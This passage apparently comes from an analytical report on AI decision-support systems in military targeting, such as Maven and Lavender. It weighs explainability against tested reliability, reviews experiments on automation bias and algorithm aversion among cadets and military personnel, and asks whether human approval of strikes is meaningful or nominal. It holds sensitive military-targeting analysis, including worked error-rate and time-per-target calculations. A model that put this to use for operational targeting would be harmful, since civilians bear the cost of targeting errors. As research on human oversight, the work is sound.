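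The comparison with a dog and its handler is persuasive where a person sees the results of many similar cases. An analyst who has checked thousands of labels may well notice that the model confuses launchers with timber lorries at dusk. The comparison is less persuasive where feedback is missing. Someone who reviews scores for suspected militants seldom learns which ones were wrong, so years of practice may produce confidence without skill. Software also changes faster than a dog's behaviour. If the Pentagon meets its goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release, a user's experience with the old model could suddenly be out of date.

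Wood states two further assumptions, that armed forces act in good faith and that they set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if that means more misses. Israeli officers described making the opposite choice with Lavender, lowering its threshold on days without enough targets. An outsider who suspects bad faith gets little reassurance from the bond between a system and its handler, and has more reason to ask for records.

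Wood's main example is the *Vincennes*' shootdown of an airliner, which Wood blames on failures of teaming and communication rather than opaque software. That seems right, since the ship's data were correct. But Wood quotes a description of the crew as overconfident in the system, while Kahn and colleagues use the same shootdown to show the danger of rejecting a machine's correct output. Because the shootdown has been used to support two opposite accounts of trust, it is poor evidence for either, though it suggests that an explanation of the software would not have saved the airliner.

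### Whether people are any less opaque

Commanders already act on conclusions whose reasoning they can't inspect. An experienced analyst may say that a vehicle "looks wrong" without being able to say why, and commanders don't examine the analyst's thought process before a strike. Wood argues that we often know how a person or a dog will act without being able to say how we know. If armies accept judgments that people can't explain, it seems inconsistent to reject software that is just as opaque and more accurate.

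Holland Michel replies in the ICRC report that human reasoning differs in kind from software's, because it includes moral considerations and an understanding of context that software can only approximate. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for legal judgements, but it doesn't show that human reasoning is less opaque. The argument is also weaker for a narrow question such as whether an object has tubes.

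Analysts also differ from models in more practical ways. An officer can ask an analyst what would change the assessment, and both know without being told that a school is not a barracks. The analyst may face a court martial for lying. Analysts' mistakes are also less uniform. If 50 headquarters each have their own analyst, one analyst's habit of mistaking timber lorries for launchers affects one headquarters, while the same flaw in a shared model affects all 50. Officers can now question language models too, but the hint experiments show that the models' answers, like people's accounts of their own motives, may omit what influenced them.

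The comparison weakens any demand that a machine reveal its inner workings, since nobody demands this of people. But a commander who hears that a vehicle "looks wrong" shouldn't order a strike on that basis when there is time to ask for a photograph. The same standard can apply to software. The commander needs reasons to believe that the target is a launcher, and those reasons can be good even if they played no part in how the model or the analyst first noticed it.

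### Whether tested reliability is enough

If a missile will hit a ship in two seconds, no one has time to read an explanation, so requiring one for each shot would in effect ban automatic interception. The commander's real judgement comes earlier, when deciding to switch on the automatic mode in a certain place for a certain period. Reliability shown in tests can support that decision if the tests match the conditions of use. Interpretability also helps at that stage, because a tester who finds that a drone detector relies on the shape of fixed wings can warn the commander not to depend on it against drones with rotors. After a mistake, investigators need the records of what happened.

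In a planned strike, by contrast, people have time to learn more about each target. Suppose a model nominates 100 vehicles as launchers and its labels are right 95 percent of the time. If the force strikes all of them based on the test results alone, it attacks five wrong vehicles. Now suppose analysts spend an hour on each vehicle, catching four of the five errors but also wrongly rejecting five real launchers. The force then strikes 91 vehicles, one of them wrong, and the share of mistaken strikes falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. A commander who skipped the check would be ignoring available information, which is hard to defend given the duty to verify targets.

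Many decisions fall between these two. With three minutes to act on a moving vehicle, an officer could look at the photograph, check when the drone took it, and read one line on the model's known weaknesses. That is much less than a full explanation, but it might be enough for the officer to notice that the model has misidentified a timber lorry.

Much more accurate models could change the balance. If a model were wrong only once in 1,000 labels, the same analysts would prevent fewer than one mistaken strike per 1,000 nominations while rejecting about 50 real launchers. A commander might then reasonably rely on the label to identify the vehicle, though not to decide whether an attack would harm too many people nearby. To show such a low error rate, testers would need about 3,000 independent labels without a mistake. They could collect these for vehicles by photographing known launchers and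 lorries, as long as the enemy's launchers looked similar.

Testers rarely have a large set of confirmed answers about who belongs to an armed group, so good test results are least able to replace an explanation for this task. A score would have to come with evidence that an analyst could check without relying on the model, such as a report from a second informant. If the only support for the score is a list of phone contacts, the analyst should be able to see the list and consider whether the person might be a journalist.

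## Trust: how soldiers respond to machine advice

Test results and explanations improve a decision only if the person who receives them responds sensibly. A soldier might follow a machine's bad advice or ignore its good advice. Researchers have begun to measure both failures among soldiers and officer cadets, and have found less blind obedience than critics of military AI tend to expect. But some of their headline figures need careful reading, and none of the experiments took place in combat.

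### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the belief that a system will do what it should, and reliance is acting on its output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself and depends mainly on how well it performs the task. If a model gets only 60 percent of its launcher labels right, it isn't trustworthy for choosing targets, even if every analyst in the headquarters trusts it.

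People can rely on a system without trusting it. An analyst who doubts the model may still accept its labels because the commander wants 200 of them by noon. Sometimes an organisation decides in advance that its people must rely on the system. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because correcting the flight computer by hand makes a crash more likely. They rely on the computer whether or not they feel confident in it. Surveys of soldiers' attitudes are therefore a poor guide to what soldiers will do.

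Calibrated reliance means following a system's advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Each piece of advice has one of four outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Missed benefit, a possible sign of algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Avoidable error, a possible sign of automation bias | Correct rejection |

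Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can cause errors of commission, such as when an analyst accepts a label that wrongly identifies an object as a launcher, and errors of omission, such as when an analyst overlooks a launcher because the system drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

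To show automation bias, a researcher has to show that people followed a model's advice more than its accuracy justified. A single error made by following the advice doesn't prove it. Suppose an analyst working alone labels 80 of 100 vehicles correctly, a model labels 90 correctly, and the analyst can't tell which of the model's labels are wrong. An analyst who always follows the model makes 10 errors instead of 20. Each of those 10 errors looks like automation bias, even though following the model was the better choice.

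### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The screen described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

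Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to switch on an AI's advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent at the peak and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who got every practice round right switched on AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

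Some of the advice was right, so participants who switched did not necessarily show automation bias. Participants also averaged only 53 percent in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

The experiment assigned right and wrong recommendations at random, so the advice was no better than chance, and the "extensively tested" AI was wrong about as often as the untested one. Participants received feedback only during practice, so they could not discover this. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a description of a system, and couldn't show whether they would adjust to its real accuracy.

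In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covered responses to AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
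| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how often wrong advice led people into error, because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The last row counts only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. On either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI.

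Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the numbers don't support this well. The researchers say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 519, which is close to the 516 in the table. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and whose answer the AI confirmed would count as having rejected good advice.

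By a rough estimate, cadets rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected a wrong answer. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, then the AI confirmed a right answer in about 199 rounds. In the remaining 59 or so, cadets rejected the correction in 30 and accepted it in 29. Time pressure probably made first answers worse than in practice, which would mean more rejected corrections, but still far fewer than nine in ten.

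The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets were better at the task than the public, who scored 52 percent during practice. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public also answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI mistakes a common experience. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. That is true of identifying aircraft, but people's willingness to believe an AI could well have changed.

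Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such a claim is a good habit when the claim is true, but in this experiment it made no difference to accuracy.

### Deciding whether to shoot

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested decisions to fire. In Australia in 2024, 81 trainee officers played a gunner who controls a remote weapon and protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger took out a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. They could click to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips had no labels, and others had right or wrong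 labels like those from object-recognition software.

The first 54 participants saw clear video, and the labels had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that people who could see the weapon did not need a label, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested another 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still made no statistically significant difference.

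The object the stranger was holding mattered much more. One camera had an unusual shape, and many participants apparently took it for a weapon. When the stranger wore military clothing and the labels on the screen were wrong, participants made the right decision 94 percent of the time if the object was a rifle and 32 percent if it was this camera, according to the researchers' model. About two in three would therefore have shot a person holding the camera, and about four in five when the footage was blurred. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the participants as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

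The camera also suggests that the clips were hard enough for labels to help, since a correct label could have prevented many of those shots. More likely, the labels did not help because they deserved little attention. Half of them were wrong by design, so ignoring them was calibrated reliance. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing warned participants that labels could be wrong. Many participants said that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

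The trials were also too small to rule out a useful effect. In the clear clips with guns and phones, the estimated share of correct decisions was 91.9 percent with wrong labels and 96.5 percent with right ones. If that difference were real, participants would make less than half as many errors with right labels as with wrong ones, but with 54 participants it could easily be chance.

Random advice did sway people in another simulation. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty, while a robot disagreed with them at random. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, and trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one. The Australian participants could watch a person move for 20 seconds, which may have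 made them more confident in what they saw. If so, the labels should have influenced them more when the clips were blurred. They said this happened, but their decisions didn't show it, perhaps because there were only 27 of them.

### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closest to real targeting. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a decision support system used for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanatory features in the interface reduced the aversion.

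Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, carried out with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

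The result is valuable because the sample was large and the participants belonged to an army that uses such systems. But comparing two sources can't show whether people approve too many strikes from both. Suppose only half of the strikes proposed by each source deserve approval, and officers approve 80 percent of the human analysts' proposals and 70 percent of the software's. They are more wary of the software but still approve at least 20 bad strikes in every 100 it proposes.

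Preferring the human source may also be reasonable, because an officer can question an intelligence analyst about a doubtful informant but cannot question a bare recommendation on a screen. The preference counts as aversion only if the software's advice was just as good and equally well supported. More information removed the gap, which suggests that some participants objected to the lack of evidence and had no fixed dislike of machines.

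People express similar doubts when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following its advice blindly. This is weaker evidence than their behaviour would be, because people may defer to a machine without noticing or admitting it.

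### Why reports from war look different

These findings are hard to reconcile with the Israeli officer's account of spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and cite The Washington Post's investigation. It described longer reviews, but those don't rule out hasty ones elsewhere. If some approvals were that hasty, several differences between the experiments and the war could explain why.

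The cadets and the Israeli participants had no daily quota of strikes to approve. An officer with a quota may approve a name in 20 seconds even without trusting the software. Kahn and colleagues accept that an army could instruct people, through its procedures, to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, but they would blame senior leaders for that, not operator bias. The experiments' findings about soldiers' trust and the reports' accounts of their reliance could therefore both be correct.

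Neither study tested exhausted people with lives at stake. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. The Australian session lasted about 20, and some participants complained that the clips felt slow. Real stakes might make people more careful, but exhaustion and fear of missing an attacker could make them less careful. Anger may also matter, because a reader who summarised *Black Box Warfare* under Schneier's post noted that more vengeful participants approved more strikes. Another reader wondered whether personnel had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

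The Australians lost trust when they saw an obvious error on the screen. Officers who approve names of suspected militants rarely get such feedback. With 50 names a day and a 10 percent error rate, an officer would pass about five wrong names daily and might not notice any of them. After a month without visible mistakes, checking can feel pointless. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People could therefore be less likely to catch the errors that remain in a more reliable model.

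Long use of a model may also change how people judge cases without it. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, and applied its bias to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has spent months with a targeting model might likewise come to identify militants the way the model does, and the analyst's apparently independent check would then repeat the model's mistake.

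In both aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. On the Maven Smart System, the analyst sees the label on the image first and then confirms or rejects it. Someone who has already written down "friendly" has a reason to stop and think when the AI's answer is "enemy", but an analyst who sees the label first may never form a separate opinion. The experiments may therefore have tested a safer arrangement than the one in use.

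The experiments are weak grounds for ruling out that soldiers in war follow machines blindly, especially when tired staff process long lists with little feedback. But none of this shows that soldiers do so.

### Whether explanations improve judgement

The Israeli experiments show that explanations can make people more willing to accept a machine's advice. That is an improvement only if people accept more of the good advice without also accepting more of the bad. Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are mistaken. Two kinds of explanation could have very different effects:

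| | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 |
| Informative explanation | 72 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 77 |

The persuasive explanation removes more of the apparent aversion, but it adds three mistaken strikes. The informative explanation barely changes total approvals and prevents ten mistaken strikes. Researchers can't tell the two apart from approval rates alone, so a test has to include recommendations they know to be wrong. *Black Box Warfare* also reports "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be a benefit if they led people to reject the bad strikes.

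The content of an explanation probably matters. The second Israeli experiment reportedly showed three pieces of source data for each strike. An officer can judge whether an intercepted call or a photograph is weak evidence, but may have nothing to check in a heat map or a fluent paragraph. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make users engage with an output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. This is consistent with the earlier civilian studies, in which explanations raised trust without making decisions more accurate.

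Radiology offers the best evidence that people can misuse good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities, and judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history did.

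The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. Their diagnoses improved when those predictions were very confident but got worse when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes behind this. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as separate evidence although both came from the same X-ray.

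Image analysts could easily make the second mistake. Suppose launchers and lorries are equally common. An analyst sees tubes on a vehicle and is 80 percent sure it is a launcher, and a model also gives 80 percent. If the two estimates were independent, each would multiply the odds by four, giving odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if the model is reacting to the same tubes, its estimate adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 80 percent. An analyst who treated the estimates as independent would wrongly pass the 89 percent threshold for firing in the Persian Gulf example.

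This experiment tested predictions, not explanations, but it suggests that an explanation for analysts should include the evidence the model used. If a display showed that the model had used only the tubes, an analyst could see that the two opinions relied on some of the same evidence. A record of where the vehicle had been that morning would probably help more, as the patient's history helped the radiologists.

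### Training

The West Point results are consistent with training reducing automation bias. All cadets learn about working with AI, and they scored almost twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the academy's efforts, but the study didn't assign some cadets to training and others to none. The academy also selects its students, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't definitively prove the effect of training. After accounting for the difference between cadets and the public, their statistical model found that a person's background in AI didn't predict whether that person followed wrong advice.

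Even if the training works, few soldiers have had it. Horowitz told Defense One that the training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Sergeants, reservists and officers late in their careers may respond differently, and Kahn and colleagues recommend testing these groups.

Practice with the particular system probably matters more than general lessons about AI. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, along with written procedures that encourage critical use. It says the Israeli military already does this. If the reports of hasty approvals are true, the training came too late, failed to reach everyone, or was outweighed by the demand for targets.

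Simulations can give trainees the feedback that real targeting lacks. If a model is wrong once in 100 labels, a trainee who reviews 50 labels has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no error at all. Instructors can plant ten errors among the 50 and afterwards show which ones the trainee missed. They should also explain that errors are rarer in real use, because an army gains little by replacing automation bias with aversion. The Australian trials suggest that without this explanation, trainees who see frequent mistakes will learn to ignore the system.

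### Deciding before seeing the advice

An interface can hide the model's label until the analyst has recorded their own. This gives the analyst a reason to look carefully at the image and leaves a record of every disagreement, which an army could use to find where its analysts and models make mistakes.

There is limited evidence that people make better decisions when they answer before seeing a machine's advice. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered first, and members of the public still followed wrong advice about 18 percent of the time. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show whether answering first helped. In one part of the radiology experiment, participants diagnosed cases without the AI and then with it, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. Committing to an answer could also make people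 stick to a wrong one when the machine is right.

Deciding before seeing the advice also takes time. The 72 seconds per decision implied by the Army's ambitions might be split into 36 seconds for the image and 36 for the advice. An army could save time by hiding the labels on only a random sample of images. But the method is of little use for rating people as suspected fighters, because a name and a phone number don't give an analyst a basis for a first answer the way a photograph of a truck does.

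### Showing past error rates

A display could show the analyst how often the system has been wrong in similar cases, for example "At dusk, 15 of the last 100 launcher labels were wrong." The cadets' response to the description of testing suggests that trained users would pay attention. In Horowitz and Kahn's wider public survey, however, information about testing mattered less to people whose trust in AI was below average. A warning display may therefore have less effect on sceptics than on people who already like the technology.

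The cadets followed an adviser more readily because they read on the screen that it was well tested, although its advice was no better. A contractor could exploit this by reporting only the best of 20 test runs. The figures on the display therefore have to come from independent tests or checked results in the field, and match current conditions. Few confirmed answers exist for ratings of suspected fighters, so the display would often have to show the error rate as unknown.

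The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still combined them badly with their own, so providing good probabilities doesn't guarantee that people will use them well. Since the AI's confident predictions helped the radiologists and its uncertain ones harmed them, a designer might show only the confident predictions and leave the other images unmarked. But an analyst could then assume that an unmarked image contains nothing, an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments didn't measure. Marking such images "not assessed" would at least tell the analyst that someone still has to look at them.

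## Whether human approval separates decision support from an autonomous weapon

The officer who approves a strike can catch the software's mistakes, and on paper that approval also makes Maven a decision support system rather than an autonomous weapon. Critics doubt that this definition marks a real difference, because an officer who approves every recommendation unread satisfies it as well as one who studies each case for an hour.

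### The formal difference

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two kinds of system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). With an autonomous weapon, people choose a type of target beforehand, such as a certain model of radar, and the weapon then finds and attacks a particular radar of that model. With decision support, the software proposes a particular radar and a person decides whether to attack it.

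An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a launcher will attack the bus unless something stops it. If decision support software makes the same mistake, it harms nobody unless a person believes the label and acts on it. The weapon's safety therefore depends mostly on the limits people set before releasing it and on any means of stopping it, while the software's safety depends more on whether users can challenge or ignore a wrong output.

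The same equipment can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon. A Patriot battery has the same radar and missiles whether or not its crew has switched on the automatic mode, so Blanchard and Bruun argue that the classification must depend on how a force uses a system, including its rules of engagement and its connections to weapons.

The classification has legal consequences. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but it is unsettled whether targeting software does. The ICRC argues that such software needs review if it is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

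### When approval is only nominal

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) takes the formal view, and classes Lavender and Gospel as decision support because people ultimately make the decisions. The case against relying on that distinction runs as follows:

1. Approval separates the two kinds of system only if the approver might decide differently from the machine.
2. To do so for good reasons, the approver needs time to look, information beyond the bare recommendation, and freedom to refuse.
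3. Some armed forces run their systems in ways that deny the approver one or more of these.
4. In those cases, the software's nominations determine what the force attacks.
5. Such a system is autonomous in effect, whatever its label.

Each condition can fail separately. An officer might have an hour to decide but see only a score on the screen, or have photographs and reports but only 20 seconds to read them. Even with enough information and time, an officer may not be free to refuse if a commander expects 50 approvals by evening.

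Blanchard and Bruun accept that decision support can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon when the operator passively approves its output. But time pressure doesn't necessarily make approval passive, because a hurried officer may still catch some errors. Whether the system is in practice an autonomous weapon depends on how many of its wrong target nominations the officer rejects.

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. One officer rejects 2 percent of them at random. This removes 20 nominations, but 10 percent of the remainder are wrong, the same share as before the review. A second officer rejects 80 of the wrong nominations and 18 of the right ones. The force then attacks 902 targets, of which 20, or 2.2 percent, are wrong. Only the first officer's approval is nominal, although both officers approve more than 90 percent of the nominations.

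Even nominal human approval lets people halt strikes, which may not be possible with an autonomous weapon. If headquarters learns that the software has been labelling ambulances as launchers, the approving officer can stop approving strikes at once. Nobody can recall an autonomous weapon that is already searching beyond radio contact. "Autonomous in effect" is therefore a fair description of how a system with nominal approval selects targets, but it understates people's ability to stop the process.

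### A thousand targets in 24 hours

People who argue that human approval is nominal usually cite the speed of the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which according to CSIS was ten times what was possible before Maven. Tech Brew reports the criticism that human oversight seems to be shrinking to "a mere rubber stamp".

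A single approval chain (an officer with authority to approve strikes and the staff who advise that officer) handling all 1,000 targets that day would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty chains working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each. The table extends the calculation to 300 to 500 targets a day, the rate at which CSIS estimates the campaign settled after three weeks (reported in Al-Monitor, 2026).

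| Targets per day | Time per target, one chain | Time per target, twenty chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (first 24 hours) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 500 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 300 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 96 minutes |

The time available to review each target depended on how many approval chains worked in parallel, a number the Pentagon hasn't published. Vision of Humanity describes an officer who reviews Maven's recommendations and either authorises a strike or forwards the file for further approval, which suggests several levels of review but gives no numbers. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran "remains unclear". A full hour for each of the 1,000 targets would have required 42 chains working round the clock. That is a lot of staff, but a country that chose when to start the war could plausibly have arranged it.

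The calculation also assumes that officers approved the targets on the day of the strikes, but much of the work probably came earlier. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, a summary of reporting by The Washington Post, says that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities, during planning for the operation. If twenty chains had reviewed 1,000 targets over 20 eight-hour days, they could have spent more than three hours on each before the war began.

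The pattern of strikes is consistent with a list of targets prepared in advance. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 targets on 5 March, so up to half of them were struck on the first day. Airwars found a similar pattern in Lebanon in September 2024, when Israel said it had hit more than 1,600 Hezbollah targets on the first day of an escalated campaign and the rate then dropped significantly. A long list of prepared targets lets an air force strike very fast at first, whether or not its staff compiled the list carefully.

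Targets prepared early can go out of date, as happened with the school in Minab, so someone has to check them again shortly before the strike. Twenty-nine minutes is probably enough time to compare a recent image with the file, if the officer has one and is allowed to remove the target from the list, but eighty-six seconds probably isn't.

The average time per decision is also a poor guide to how long an officer has when a target appears without warning. If a launcher will drive away in ten minutes, the officer has at most ten minutes to decide, even if that day's average is an hour and a half.

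A claim by Palantir, which makes Maven, supports the critics better than the first-day total does. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. If an analyst works about 1,000 hours in six months and 80 hours in two weeks, the labour per target fell from 50–100 hours to about five minutes.

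Analysts presumably spent most of the earlier hours gathering data. If they spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Project Maven's first director recalled, they still spent one and a half to three hours analyzing each target in 2003. Taken literally, the two claims imply that the time people spend analyzing each target has fallen to between a twentieth and a fortieth of what it was. Sankar has a product to sell, and the figures describe preparing targets, not approving them. But an approver has more to check in a file that a colleague assembled in five minutes than in one that took several hours of thought.

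### The testimony of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses discussed these questions before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among growing concerns.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mysyshyn said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Mysyshyn argued that in many scenarios the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to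 challenge the system.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that when AI compresses the steps before a strike, it becomes hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real discernment. Defenders of the system face this difficulty as much as critics do. An army that records only who approved a strike and when can't show that the approval was careful, even if it was.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued that policymakers shouldn't focus only on how autonomous a system is. Chapa would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. Checking only for human approval misses the risks these questions address. A gun that follows written rules and fires by itself at incoming missiles may raise fewer worries than a learned model that rates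 people, even if an officer must approve the ratings.

### Where judgement enters the targeting cycle

Mysyshyn's approval button appears late in the process, because in American doctrine the commander decides only after staff have nominated targets and compared weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They reject the assumption that such systems are benign because they only assist people.

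Suppose a model summarises 40 intelligence reports on a building for a commander, but omits the one report that mentions a clinic on the ground floor. The commander, who is free to refuse, studies the summary for an hour and approves the strike. More time with the summary would not have revealed the clinic. Planners share the duty to take precautions, so they need to check what the software has left out while they are still building the file.

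Dorsey and Bo base their case study on disputed reports of Israeli use of AI in Gaza, so their account of what happened there is only as reliable as those reports. Their point about the sequence of decisions applies to any headquarters where software filters what the commander sees, whether or not the reports are accurate.

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, also divide the choice into parts, but they are more optimistic. The three US Air Force officers say that asking whether people or algorithms should make life-and-death choices sets up a false dichotomy. Their four steps are listing the alternatives, defining the possible results of each, estimating the probability of each result, and deciding how much each result is worth. They argue that machines should do most of the first three, because people are bad at probability,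 and that only people should do the fourth.

A simple case shows how this would work. A commander values destroying a launcher at 100 points and counts each expected civilian death as minus 20. (The law sets no such exchange rate.) Software offers two options:

- Striking now has a 90 percent chance of success and would kill two civilians on average, for a score of 90 − 40 = 50.
- Striking at night has a 60 percent chance of success and would kill 0.2 civilians on average, for a score of 60 − 4 = 56.

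The software recommends waiting for night. But if it had wrongly estimated only 0.5 deaths from striking now, that option would have scored 80 and the software would have recommended it, even though the commander's values were the same. If the software had never listed the night attack, the commander might not have thought of it either. Human control requires that people make the value judgements, but this is not enough, because errors in the first three steps can change the outcome just as much.

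DeWees and colleagues add that commanders could enter their values in advance so that systems could act at machine speed when necessary. If such a system then attacked a target without further approval, it would be an autonomous weapon by Blanchard and Bruun's definition, even though a person had made the value judgement.

### Meaningful control and appropriate judgement

In the debate over autonomous weapons, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and called for such control over "individual attacks". The US directive on autonomy in weapons instead requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

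A person has control if they can direct and stop a weapon, and exercises judgement if they properly consider the use of force, which can happen much earlier. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic defences for ten minutes, after checking that no friendly vessel is near, has exercised judgement without controlling each shot. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds controls each attack, but only in the sense that it can't happen without a click, and exercises hardly any judgement. Read literally, a requirement for either control or judgement can allow a failure that the other would prevent.

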